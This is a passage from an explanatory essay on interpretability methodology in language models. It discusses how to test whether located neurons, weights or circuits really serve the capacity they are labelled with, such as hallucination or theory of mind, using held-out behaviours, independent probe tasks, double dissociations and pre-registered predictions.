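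They then tried the classifier on another set of factual questions, biomedical questions, and questions about things that don't exist, such as who manufactures the medicine "volor pri octacap". Across six models, it beat a classifier built on randomly chosen neurons in every case except Llama 3.1 8B on the invented things, where it was right 43.1% of the time and the random-neuron classifier 50.6%.

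In their most distant test, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, models generally became more likely to accept a false premise, follow a misleading text, drop a correct answer when challenged and obey harmful instructions. They concluded that the neurons encode over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they seem to want, rather than factual errors as such. This was a sensible use of a held-out behaviour because the result changed their account of what the neurons do.

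The same behaviour can also have different names in different tests. In the retrieval-head study, a model that repeats what the document says counts as factual. In one test of over-compliance, a passage contains a false claim about Marie Curie, and a model that repeats it counts as too compliant. A component that makes the model follow the text it is given could therefore be labelled as serving factuality or over-compliance, depending on which test the researchers chose.

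Cavus, Sabu and colleagues later re-examined the claim in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. Their five-step protocol tests whether the located neurons are special or whether many other sets would have done as well. They applied it to Google's small Gemma 3 4B model, using factual questions from TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and NQ-Open (web-search questions).

| Step | Warning sign | Result |
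|---|---|---|
| Look for neurons outside the set that closely track those inside it (correlation above 0.7) | More than about 30% of the set have one | 19 of 22 did |
| Locate the neurons again on resampled data, at least five times | Mean Jaccard below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Locate them again with a penalty that spreads weight over similar neurons | Overlap below 50% | 0% to 25% |
| Suppress or amplify the neurons and compare with random ones from the same layers | No effect beyond the random neurons | Accuracy fell 2.4 points on TriviaQA |
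| Locate them on other datasets and models | Mean Jaccard at or near zero | 0.29, 0.08 and 0 between datasets |

The first three results have a common cause. When many neurons rise and fall together, the original penalty keeps one of them more or less arbitrarily and drops the rest. The chosen neurons carry information about hallucination, but so do others that the procedure could have chosen. Cavus and colleagues call their thresholds rules of thumb, but most of these results aren't close to the thresholds.

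Cavus and colleagues regard the intervention as a success because suppressing the neurons lowered accuracy on TriviaQA significantly, from 49.6% to 47.2%. However, suppressing random neurons lowered it to 48.2%, which is more than half of that drop. The drop is also odd, because one would expect suppressing neurons that promote hallucination to make answers *more* accurate. Amplifying them lowered accuracy as well, to 49.0%, which looks more like a general disturbance than control over a particular behaviour. The researchers did not check whether the intervention harmed other abilities, but they say this should be done.

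The classifiers transferred between datasets better than the neurons did. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. The classifier trained on TriviaQA scored 0.81 there, 0.87 on BioASQ and 0.72 on NQ-Open. The one trained on BioASQ scored 0.97 there but only 0.63 on TriviaQA and 0.65 on NQ-Open. All six transfers beat guessing, even those between BioASQ and NQ-Open, which had no selected neurons in common. Finding different neurons on two datasets is therefore only weak evidence against a shared mechanism. Successful transfer is also weak evidence that the mechanism has a unique location.

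### When the new test shares the old shortcut

All three of those datasets ask for short factual answers. Cavus and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, labelled the case "faithful" if all ten were right and "hallucinated" if none were, and discarded the rest. They counted an explicit refusal to answer as wrong, so a question that the model declined all ten times would have been labelled "hallucinated".

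A classifier could do well on this by detecting unfamiliar questions rather than hallucinated answers. It would then transfer from trivia to biomedicine because both datasets contain familiar and unfamiliar questions. A classifier that detected hallucination would transfer just as well, so the result can't show which of the two the classifier detects.

Ablation has the same limit. If weights located with false-belief stories implement a shortcut, ablating them will lower scores on any benchmark where that shortcut works. Testing a behaviour with a different name doesn't help unless the shortcut fails on the new task.

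Shared format is a likely confound because benchmarks use so few formats. Tsvilodub and colleagues located units with forced-choice items and measured the damage with multiple-choice benchmarks. Units that help a model choose among listed answers could therefore be picked out by the first and, when damaged, lower scores on the second. Damaging them should also lower scores on other tasks in the same format, so a spared task is evidence against this explanation only if it shares that format. A free-response test of irony would be more informative than another dozen multiple-choice benchmarks.

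### What a failure to transfer shows

Suppose that ablating C, which researchers found with false-belief stories, lowers scores on new stories of that kind but not on a benchmark about hints. The label on C may be wrong because C tracks the locations of objects, which hints don't involve. The hints benchmark may be invalid because models answer its questions by recognising stock phrases. Theory of mind may also not be one capacity, and understanding false beliefs and taking hints may depend on different parts of the model. Finally, the null result on hints may mean only that the ablation was too weak or that other components took over.

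In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) used five models to train classifiers on six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and faults in computer code. When they tested each classifier on all six, AUROC averaged 0.783 on the domain it was trained on and 0.563 on the others. They conclude that hallucination is a family of processes that differ between domains rather than a single capacity.

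The other readings fit as well. Vaddi and Vaddi counted every wrong answer as a hallucination. The finance task was to label a phrase as positive, negative or neutral, and few people would call a wrong label a hallucination. On this reading, several of the benchmarks don't measure hallucination. The role assigned to the neurons may also be wrong. Switching them off changed the rate of wrong answers by less than 0.2 percentage points even within their own domain, so they can hardly be causing the errors.

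Some classifiers did worse than guessing when transferred to another domain. In one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.21 on moral judgement. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the same neurons signal error in one domain and correctness in the other. But both tasks have two possible answers, so the classifier may only have learned to detect "yes". It would then do worse than guessing if the model tends to be wrong when it answers "yes" about code and right when it answers "yes" about morals. Vaddi and Vaddi did not test this explanation, and some of their comparisons use as few as 26 examples.

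The results of Cavus and colleagues are compatible with those of Vaddi and Vaddi. Cavus and colleagues' classifiers kept some of their accuracy on other datasets of the same kind, while Vaddi and Vaddi's kept little on tasks that differed in subject, format and what counts as an error. One would expect this pattern if the neurons reflect something about answering short factual questions.

Testing more held-out behaviours can help decide between the three readings. If ablating C also spares irony, deception and white lies, the most likely problem is the label on C. If it harms all of these and spares only the hints benchmark, the problem is more likely to be that benchmark. If the behaviours fall into groups, researchers can use each group to locate a component, then ablate that component and test all the other groups. If each ablation mainly harms the group used to locate the component, that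 would support the view that theory of mind has several parts.

That last conclusion is too easy to draw if researchers consider it only after a failure, because they can always keep the label by saying that the behaviour C doesn't affect belongs to some other part of theory of mind. After they have done this a few times, the "theory-of-mind component" affects only stories about moved objects, and we have no more reason to think that a benchmark that depends on it measures theory of mind than to think that those stories do.

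## Independent probe tasks: what else does the component do?

Suppose ablating a component lowers scores on false-belief stories, irony and hints. The component may implement theory of mind, or it may do something more basic that all three tasks need. An *independent probe task* is one on which these two explanations predict different results. Researchers choose it without reference to the locating test's results, so they can't pick a task they already expect to give a favorable result. It also either tests the same capacity as the locating test or has the same surface features, but not both.

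Ablating the component should lower performance on another story about moved keys whether the component serves theory of mind or some feature of the stories, because that task shares both with the benchmark. Long division shares neither, so testing it can show that the ablation damaged the whole model, but not what the component contributes to performance on the stories.

### A copying task and a door log

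For theory of mind, one useful probe is to have the model repeat a long passage about how volcanoes form, word for word. Like a false-belief task, this requires reading English and keeping words in order, but the passage doesn't describe anyone's beliefs.

Another probe requires the model to infer a belief without using a story. The model reads a building's door log. At 9:00 the system set the door code to 4417 and emailed it to Ana and Ben. At 11:30 it changed the code to 8820 and emailed only Ben. Researchers then ask which code Ana will try first. The answer is 4417. The log contains no drawers, no one leaving the room and no phrase like "doesn't look inside". Researchers can also ask which code opens the door now. Answering that requires following the same events but not working out what Ana believes.

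The table gives the result one would expect if component C did only one job.

| What C does | Copying | Which code will Ana try? | Which code opens the door? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out what people believe | Spared | Suffers | Spared |
| Keeps track of word positions | Suffers | Suffers | Suffers |
| Matches stock phrases in stories | Spared | Spared | Spared |
| Keeps track of what is where | Spared | Suffers | Suffers |

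The question about the door can distinguish the first job from the last, which the copying task and the question about Ana can't do. The distinction matters because, in the study that ablated units located with belief stories, entity tracking performance fell about as much as theory of mind performance.

### How a probe changes the odds

In the earlier example, the drop on benchmark B left $H_1$ and $H_2$ equally likely and nearly eliminated $H_3$. Suppose the shortcut in $H_2$ is tracking word positions. The team ablates C and runs the copying probe. The probabilities below are again illustrative.

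| Hypothesis | Belief before | Chance that copying is spared | Belief if spared | Belief if it suffers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $H_1$: both need T | 0.486 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| $H_2$: both rest on one shortcut | 0.486 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| $H_3$: A needs T, B does not | 0.027 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

For $H_1$, if copying is spared, the calculation is

$$\frac{0.486 \times 0.8}{0.486 \times 0.8 + 0.486 \times 0.1 + 0.027 \times 0.8} \approx 0.85$$

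This one copying test helps distinguish $H_1$ from $H_2$, which ten more story benchmarks could not do, because its result is eight times as likely under $H_1$ as under $H_2$. The probability under $H_1$ is 0.8 rather than 1 because C might have a second function that copying depends on.

The probe does not change the odds between $H_1$ and $H_3$, which stay at 18 to 1 whatever the result. It tests the label on C, and only the drop on B is evidence about whether B needs whatever C carries. The probe also tests only for the rival explanation it was designed to detect. If the shortcut were matching stock phrases, copying would probably be spared under $H_2$ as well as $H_1$, and the result would barely change the odds between them.

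### Double dissociation

Suppose ablating C lowers accuracy on the question about Ana from 80% to 50% and on copying from 97% to 96%. The larger drop could mean that C helps the model handle beliefs, or only that the question about Ana is more fragile, so that almost any damage to the model would affect it first.

Researchers can rule out fragility as the full explanation by finding a second component with the opposite effect. If ablating component D lowers copying from 97% to 60% but leaves the question about Ana at 79%, fragility can't explain both results, because each task withstands an ablation that harms the other. This pattern is called a *double dissociation*. It shows that the two tasks depend on partly different components, but not that C serves beliefs in particular, because C might track where objects are.

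*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) describes half of a double dissociation in people. Patients whose brain damage is confined to the language areas have serious trouble with language but largely keep arithmetic, reasoning and theory of mind. Language models don't show this. When AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated the units that responded most to language, the models could no longer understand their input, so they could not do any task given in words. A double dissociation in a language model therefore has to be between two tasks that are both given in words, like copying and the door log.

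### The weights "sensitive" to theory of mind

Wu and colleagues ran a copying probe on the weights they had located with false-belief stories. They write in their summary that perturbing "as little as 0.001%" of a model's weights is enough, but this figure gives only the order of magnitude. Before they removed the weights that also mattered for ordinary web text, the share was 0.003% for Llama 3 8B (a little over 200,000 weights) and 0.004% for Qwen2.5 7B. Across the models, it ranged from 0.0002% to 0.005%.

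| Score | Llama 3 8B intact | Ablated | Qwen2.5 7B intact | Ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight story types | 61.7% | 49.0% | 66.9% | 43.4% |
| False belief, mislabelled container | 66.0% | 32.0% | 55.0% | 25.0% |
| False belief, moved object | 48.0% | 20.0% | 42.5% | 12.5% |
| Average of the six control types | 63.3% | 56.7% | 72.9% | 51.7% |

The control stories are already a kind of probe. They share the wording of the false-belief stories, but a model can answer them by reporting where the object is or what is in the bag. In Llama 3 8B, the false-belief scores fell by 31 points on average and the control scores by less than 7, as one would hope for a theory-of-mind component. In Qwen2.5 7B, the gap was much smaller, with false-belief scores falling by 30 points and control scores by 21.

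These are two of the most favourable models. Averaged over all fourteen models that encode position by rotation, accuracy fell by 8.7 points on false-belief stories and by 12.7 points on the controls. It fell more on false-belief stories than on controls in only five of the fourteen. Some of the smaller models had little room to fall, since they started with only about a fifth of the false-belief stories right. But among the four models that started above 50%, two fell more on false belief and two fell more on the controls. The controls also involve beliefs, though true ones, so the results could still fit a very broad label that covers both, but that label would need to be tested on tasks with no beliefs at all.

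For each model, Wu and colleagues reported the most damaging of 25 settings. They describe no separate stories for choosing it, so they apparently chose it on the same benchmark they used to report the damage. With a random error of 1 point, as before, chance would typically inflate the largest of 25 drops by about 2 points. That is small compared with the losses in the table, though not for every model. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B, the most damaging setting lowered the average by 0.1 points, while accuracy on one type of false-belief story rose from 18.5% to 54.5%.

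In the copying probe, the models had to repeat passages of 2 to 100 tokens from Wikipedia articles. Most of the ablated models did markedly worse than the intact ones, especially on the longer passages. Wu and colleagues published these results as graphs, without the underlying numbers. Their score is the share of the passage's tokens that appear anywhere in the model's output, so a model that repeated every word in reverse order would score 100%. If the ablation mainly disturbs word order, much of the damage would not show up in the score.

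Most of the ablated models also did worse on MMLU, but the drops were small in global facts and high-school mathematics, and a few scores in those subjects rose. Wu and colleagues conclude that long-term memory stayed mostly intact and suggest that the weights may be more closely related to short-term memory. This alternative label fits the copying results at least as well as "theory of mind" does.

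Their own explanation was that the ablation disturbs attention to the first token, and their measurements inside Llama 3 8B give a sense of how much. From the average lengths and angles they report, the inner product of a query and that token's key before and after ablation was about

$$12.95 \times 4.22 \times \cos 66.5^\circ \approx 21.8 \qquad 12.76 \times 3.91 \times \cos 69.2^\circ \approx 17.7$$

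which is a fall of roughly a fifth. They took these measurements only at positions where attention had already shifted, so the typical change is probably smaller. In one example, the model read the opening lines of *The Waste Land*. After ablation, a head that had attended to words like "the" and "of" attended to commas instead.

Jamba, the one model without rotating positions, copies badly as passages get longer even without ablation, yet it averages 61.8% on the stories, almost the same as Llama 3 8B. So a model can reach this score without being good at copying. In the other models, the ablation may disturb attention in a way that harms both copying and the stories, without either task depending on the other.

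This evidence supports the label "ToM-sensitive", since changing the weights changes the scores in most of the models, but it doesn't support "theory-of-mind parameters". In the example above, a drop in copying left theory of mind at 0.18 and word positions at 0.81. The actual results are, if anything, worse for the label, because scores on the controls and MMLU fell too. To their credit, Wu and colleagues ran the probe and reported it prominently. They treated the drop in copying as part of the explanation of how theory of mind fails, but it was also a reason to doubt the label.

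The comparison with random weights doesn't help here. Most sets of 200,000 weights drawn at random from about seven billion would have no effect, so weights that mattered for spelling would also have had a larger effect than the random ones. A more demanding comparison would use weights located by the same method but with a different test, such as arithmetic.

### Localizers in language models

Two studies of localizers include comparisons of this kind. AlKhamissi and colleagues first looked for language units. They gave ten models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, the same material neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain, and ranked units by how much more they responded to the sentences.

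Ablating the 0.125% of units chosen this way lowered scores on three language benchmarks with an effect size of 0.8, or 0.8 times the typical spread of the scores. Ablating random units had an effect size of 0.1. With 1% of the chosen units ablated, Mistral 7B could no longer finish "The quick brown fox" and wrote "fool" repeatedly, whereas with 1% of random units ablated it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". The located units also responded more to sentences than to equations or computer code, a contrast the localizer had not tested.

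The same method worked much less well for theory of mind. AlKhamissi and colleagues located units by contrasting ten false-belief stories with ten stories about outdated photographs, maps or records. They then ablated the top 1% and tested ten models on ToMi, a benchmark of computer-generated stories about moved objects. They found specialised units in four of the models. They also looked for units involved in demanding reasoning, by contrasting hard sums like 151 + 192 with easy ones like 7 + 15, and found specialised units in three.

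Even these counts may be too high. AlKhamissi and colleagues appear to have sorted the models by whether ablating the located units did more harm than ablating random ones, and then tested each group for a significant effect. A group chosen for showing an effect is likely to pass such a test. The language result doesn't have this problem, because it held in all ten models. But every benchmark in the study was in words, so the label "language" is hard to get wrong.

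Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) studied the harder cases further in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. Two of the four authors had also worked on the first study. They tested 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which also accept images. The models had 3 to 90 billion weights. For each localizer, they ablated the top 1% of units and compared the damage with that from ablating the 1% that responded least and from ablating a random 1%, repeating the random draw 15 times.

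Three benchmarks tested theory of mind, one with short stories, one with longer and more complex stories, and one with conversations among several people. Three more tested mathematics, one in text and two with images. Ablating the top units did not do significantly more harm than the controls on any of the six. On MATH, the text benchmark, ablating the least responsive units did significantly more harm than ablating the top ones.

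Jamaa and colleagues then swapped the localizers. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, ablating the units located with arithmetic problems lowered scores more than ablating the units located with belief stories. They conclude that the method may not pick out the units that matter for either ability.

The sizes of the drops appear only in charts, and a non-significant difference across eleven models, or five for the image benchmarks, doesn't prove that the true difference is zero. The least responsive units may not be a clean control either. If the ranking puts units that prefer easy sums at the bottom, those units could be quite active and useful for any sum.

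The swap also has an innocent explanation. Neuroscientists use hard sums to locate the brain's *multiple demand network*, which helps with many kinds of difficult task, including memory tasks and logic puzzles. If the sums located something similar in the models, ablating it *should* harm performance on theory-of-mind benchmarks, especially the difficult ones. The units located with sums would then have too narrow a name, but the swap alone would not count against the theory-of-mind units. Ablating the theory-of-mind units did no more harm than ablating random units, which is stronger evidence against their label because it suggests that the localizer had not found anything theory of mind in particular depends on.

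Ten stories per condition is very few for ranking hundreds of thousands of units. It is enough in a brain scan because neighbouring brain cells tend to respond alike, so the scan can average over them. There is no reason to expect this of neighbouring units in a language model. Jamaa and colleagues recommend larger and more varied sets of items. The later study that used 1,400 items found slightly more damage than in its control.

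Ablating the "theory-of-mind units" found by the belief-story localizer is a weak way to validate a benchmark. It may well lower the benchmark's score, but ablating a random 1% of units, or the units that respond to sums, might lower it by as much or more.

### Circuits that serve every task

Removing a located set of components can harm performance far more than removing a random set, yet still reveal nothing about a particular task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested for this in five models with 2 to 4 billion weights, using six tasks: addition, logical expressions, working out which of two people receives something, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a benchmark of school science questions.

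For each of 1,000 questions per task, they made an altered version with a different answer and estimated how much each part of the model contributed to the difference. The top 10% of parts formed that question's circuit. Parts that appeared in at least half of these circuits formed the task's circuit, which they ablated and tested on 200 new questions. They did this first with whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and then with individual neurons inside the MLPs.

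If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy lost on task A when they ablate task B's circuit, their *specificity gap* for A is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

A gap of zero means a task's own circuit matters no more to it than the circuits of the other five tasks do. A large gap for every task would be a double dissociation between many pairs of tasks. The table gives results for two ways of estimating contributions, EAP-IG and RelP. "Recurring share" is the fraction of a question's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. "Advantage over random" is the extra accuracy lost compared with ablating a random set, as a fraction of the intact score.

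| Circuit | Specificity gap (points) | Recurring share (median) | Advantage over random (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | 0.7 | 88.6% | 56% |
| Heads and blocks, RelP | 5.4 | 78.4% | 11% |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 29.4 | 3.9% | 49% |
| Neurons, RelP | 26.8 | 4.5% | 50% |

In the first row, ablating the circuits of unrelated tasks harms addition about as much as ablating the circuits found for addition. A researcher who compared the addition circuits only with random sets would miss this and think they had found a convincing "addition circuit", because these circuits recur from question to question and ablating them does much more harm than ablating random sets. The circuits for addition and ARC even overlapped, so a drop in ARC scores after ablating the "addition circuit" would not show that ARC's school science questions measure arithmetic.

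Part of this result is less surprising than it looks. In Llama 3.2 3B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, and no model could be expected to do much without them. A random set drawn from the rest of the model contains no MLP blocks, so the 56% advantage is probably inflated. RelP selects fewer blocks, and its gap is somewhat larger, though still small.

The neuron-level circuits are much more specific, but ablating them still hurts other tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating a task's own neurons removed all of the accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of it on the colour questions and the two ARC sets. Ablating another task's neurons still removed 26% to 31% on these tasks. The neuron-level circuits are also a far smaller part of the model. When Li and Subramani built them from the top 30% of neurons instead of the top 10%, the gap between ablating a task's own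 neurons and ablating another task's fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points for EAP-IG. Some of the difference between the two levels may therefore come from how much of the model they ablated.

There were exceptions in both directions. Ablating only the heads and blocks in the addition circuit that were not in another task's circuit cost addition 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks 25%. At the neuron level, ablating the circuit for working out who receives something did not change accuracy on that task.

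The overlap between neuron-level circuits looks more like evidence of a shared capacity. The two ARC sets shared far more neurons with each other (a Jaccard similarity of 0.35 to 0.56) than any other pair of tasks (0.19 at most). The colour questions are also multiple choice, so format alone doesn't explain the overlap. A theory-of-mind label would be much better supported if circuits for false belief and irony overlapped in this way, and neither overlapped with circuits for copying or sums. But only about 4% of the neurons important to a typical question belonged to the task's circuit, so the label would describe only a small part of what the model does on each question.

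In Llama 3.2 3B, Li and Subramani found 17 heads and blocks shared by all six tasks. One of the heads is an attention sink. Wu and colleagues disturbed this kind of attention pattern when they ablated the weights located with false-belief stories. A locating test can easily pick out components like this because almost every task depends on them.

Earlier researchers sometimes took shared components as a sign that a model uses the same method for two tasks. Li and Subramani cite a study of GPT-2 Medium in which the circuits for two tasks shared 78% of their attention heads. They object that the shared heads might be needed for every task. The same objection applies to any benchmark whose main support is that it shares a component with a trusted test.

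Their two estimation methods also select different components to ablate. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and blocks had an average similarity of only 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks averaged 0.56. A claim about "the" circuit for a task therefore depends on which method researchers used to find it.

### Do the probes need validating too?

One might object that a probe can have the same flaw as the benchmark. If false-belief stories can be a poor test of theory of mind, so can the question about Ana's door code. A model could answer it by finding the last email sent to Ana, which works on this log, without considering what she believes. If each probe needs another to justify it, the validation never ends.

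Probes are easier to justify than benchmarks because they have to meet a weaker requirement. A theory-of-mind benchmark has to rank models by theory of mind, while the copying probe only requires that disabling C is more likely to impair copying if C tracks word positions than if C works out what people believe. We can accept this without a theory of copying, and anyone can check a copied passage against the original.

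A probe can still fail at this modest job. The model might paraphrase a passage when it should repeat it, or copy so badly when intact that no further damage could show. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the copying probe is faulty, in which case copying is as likely to be spared as not, whatever C does. The chance that it is spared is then

$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.71 \quad \text{under } H_1, \qquad 0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.22 \quad \text{under } H_2$$

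and a spared result favours $H_1$ by a factor of about 3, where a sound probe would have favoured it by 8.

Now add a second probe for word positions, such as asking for the fourth item on a shopping list. Suppose it is equally likely to be faulty, but for a different reason, such as that the model counts badly. If both probes are spared, the evidence multiplies:

$$\left(\frac{0.71}{0.22}\right)^2 \approx 10$$

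Two doubtful probes with unrelated faults are worth more than one sound probe. But if they share a fault, so that both are faulty together and then give the same result by chance, the factor is only

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.8^2 + 0.3 \times 0.5}{0.7 \times 0.1^2 + 0.3 \times 0.5} \approx 3.8$$

which is barely better than using one of them. So it matters less how many probes a team runs than whether they could go wrong for the same reason. Two copying tasks that both ignore word order would count as little more than one.

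Disagreement between probes is also useful. If copying suffers but the model still finds the fourth item on the list, the team should check its copying task before attributing a loss of word positions to C. If the model gives the wrong code for Ana but the right code for the door, and also fails on a log about meeting times in which Ana hasn't heard of a change, the rule about emails becomes a less likely explanation. This holds only if no such rule would work on the new log. None of these tasks has to be a trusted measure of theory of mind, but their faults must differ enough that one task can reveal another's.

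## Registering in advance what a component is predicted to do

Suppose a team ablates C, and accuracy falls by 12 points on the question of which code Ana will try, 6 points on copying and 2 points on a benchmark about hints. The team could write that C serves theory of mind, that copying was largely spared, and that the hints benchmark must be flawed because it hardly depends on a theory-of-mind component. If the hints score had fallen by 10 points instead, the team could have written that the benchmark was valid and the label was confirmed. Kim and colleagues had a similar choice over GSM8K and blamed the benchmark.

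If a team would claim support for its label whatever happened, the claim is no evidence for a reader who hears only the conclusion:

$$\frac{P(\text{claims support} \mid \text{label right})}{P(\text{claims support} \mid \text{label wrong})} = \frac{1}{1} = 1$$

Suppose the team says beforehand which results it will count as support, and those results would occur 70% of the time if the label is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong. A claim of support then favours the label by a factor of 7. *Pre-registration* is meant to achieve this by having the team fix and time-stamp a prediction, and the rule for judging it, before seeing the relevant data.

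Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that studies of single neurons relied too much on intuition, and asked for clear hypotheses that a result could refute. Researchers still often assign role labels without such a hypothesis. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) re-examined an attention head that earlier researchers had called a "previous-token head". On 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the head's strongest attention in only 42% of cases. Whether this refutes the label depends on how often a previous-token head should attend most strongly to the previous token, which the name doesn't specify.

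### How much depends on the analyst

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much a claim about a model's internals can change when the analyst makes different but defensible choices. Mahale searched GPT-2 small for a circuit that completes sentences like "After Tom and Lucy went to the shop, Tom gave a bag to", and varied seven choices in the search: the method of scoring connections, the method of ablation, the altered prompts used for comparison, the measure of success, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts, and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation.

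The plan had 18,480 combinations. One scoring method crashed every time, which left 15,840, and 7,561 of those produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers it mainly used (early, middle or late) and how widely it was spread over the model's components. Nine different statements came out. If a share $p_c$ of the circuits gives statement $c$, the chance that two randomly chosen circuits give different statements is about

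$$1 - \sum_c p_c^2 \approx 0.73$$

The most common conclusion, drawn from 41% of the circuits, was that the behaviour is spread over many components, mainly in early layers. The second most common, drawn from 28%, was that it depends on a few components, mainly in late layers. Two competent analysts could study the same model with the same software and reach contradictory conclusions.

The 73% overstates how much they would disagree about location, because it also counts disagreements about size. Comparing only the layers, and only between circuits with the same number of connections, gives 27%. But that average includes the largest circuits, which all led to the same statement. Among circuits of up to 2,000 connections, the full statements differed in 34% to 58% of same-sized pairs. Fixing the most influential choice, the measure of success, only reduced the original 73% to 59%. The circuits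 carried some information, since statements from random circuits of matching size differed more often. Mahale tested one small model on one task, so the percentages may not apply to other models or tasks.

Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five models on a copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections but also worked on the words used to extract the others, and in all but the smallest model a core shared by most of them recovered at least 99% of the performance. On the sentence task, however, Mahale found that two circuits succeeded and failed on the same prompts hardly more often than chance would produce. Either result is a problem for a team that has labelled a component, because the component may be one of many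 that would have served equally well, or another team's component for the same task may do something else.

Small details of method can matter just as much. Makou and colleagues found that apparent accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points when they kept all the outgoing connections of a circuit's parts instead of only the selected ones. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) looked for shared attention heads in two models that choose steps in short proofs. The overlap was high when they used a fixed rule to break ties between equally scored heads, but fell sharply when they broke ties at random. Whether disabling a head supports a causal claim also depends partly on exactly what the code sets to zero, according to *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), a study of GPT-2 small.

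If an ablation has no real effect and a team tries 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Analyses of the same data aren't independent, so the true chance is usually lower. But the team can also choose which benchmarks to mention and, as in the opening example, what to call a 6-point drop.

### What to write down

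A registration has to remove these choices. The search for components can stay exploratory if the team freezes its result before the test. *ObserverBench* (2026) shows how to do this with attention heads. It ranked 784 heads by where they attended, ablated only the top 32 on one set of prompts, and used a fixed rule to choose eight. It then tested those eight on 256 separate prompts against control heads from the same layers. It matched the controls on attention and output size without looking at what ablating them did, because controls known to have little effect would have made almost any eight heads look important.

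Researchers can also use a control to define in advance what result would make them withdraw a label. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) tested attention heads that seemed to carry information about how genes regulate one another. Ablating them did not change how well the model predicted the results of altering genes, whereas ablating 20 random heads lowered its score slightly, from 0.704 to 0.697. Someone who had called the first group "regulatory heads" could have agreed beforehand to drop the name if ablating random heads lowered the score more.

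The predictions should also be ones on which rival accounts differ. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes a translation model that may use a person's gender directly or infer it from the person's profession. Both accounts are consistent with repeated tests on familiar text, and only their different predictions for unfamiliar text can distinguish them. For theory of mind, the door log and the copying task distinguish rival accounts in the same way.

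A short registration for the running example might look like this. The numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component C | The 2,000 units in the attached list, located in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with 400 false-belief stories |
| Ablation | Set each unit to its average activation on ordinary web text, at every token |
| Tasks that should suffer | 2,000 questions about which code a person will try; then benchmark B |
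| Tasks that should be spared | 2,000 questions about which code opens the door; copying 2,000 passages, scored with word order |
| Size of effect | A task "suffers" if the whole 95% interval for the drop is above 10 points, and is "spared" if the whole interval is below 5; anything else is undecided |
| Controls | 100 random sets of 2,000 units from the same layers, matched for average activation |
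| No verdict | The intact model scores below 70% on the task |
| Withdraw the label if | The question about the person is spared, or the question about the door or the copying task suffers, or more than 5 of the 100 control sets lower the question about the person as much as C does |
| Benchmark B | Run it only if all the predictions about the other tasks hold. If B is spared, report that B does not depend on C, and leave the label alone |

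The last entry prevents the double reading by having the team judge the label first, on tasks other than B. The team then can't use B's result to defend the label, or use the label to explain away B's result. Under this plan, the team in the opening example would have had to call both its 12-point drop and its 6-point drop undecided, and would not have gone on to the hints benchmark.

The number of questions matters because "spared" has to mean more than "we found no significant drop". If both versions of the model answer a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the margin of error on the difference is roughly

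$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.8$ and 2,000 questions, the margin is 2.5 points, so a measured drop of 2 points would count as spared. With 200 questions, the margin is 7.8 points, and even a measured drop of zero would be inconclusive. The formula treats the two runs as independent, but asking both versions the same questions usually narrows the margin. A program can generate any number of door logs, so 2,000 questions is a reasonable requirement.

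### What researchers have registered so far

In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) registered predictions about which grammar rules a small model keeps during training. One rule is that the pronoun after "Sue cried because" should be "she". Models trained on web text learned this rule and then lost it, although the text still contained examples of it. Li and Sreedhar predicted when this would happen, then edited the training text to destroy or restore the rule.

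Of their 42 predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 received no verdict. They had also named results that would refute a whole group of claims. Seven of these applied, and two occurred. In one case, they had predicted that adding supporting sentences would restore the lost rule, but no amount did. In the other, they had assumed that every model trained on web text would end below 50% on the rule, but one finished at 77%.

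One edit meant to destroy the pronoun rule also damaged unrelated grammar in two of three runs. The prediction would otherwise have passed, but Li and Sreedhar had said beforehand that such damage would void the result, so they recorded "no verdict". Researchers who ablate "theory-of-mind" weights could set the same rule in advance for cases where copying suffers too. The plan still left gaps. One prediction was that unrelated abilities would stay "within noise", and Li and Sreedhar didn't define this as 5 points until they were scoring it, though they did so before computing the verdict.

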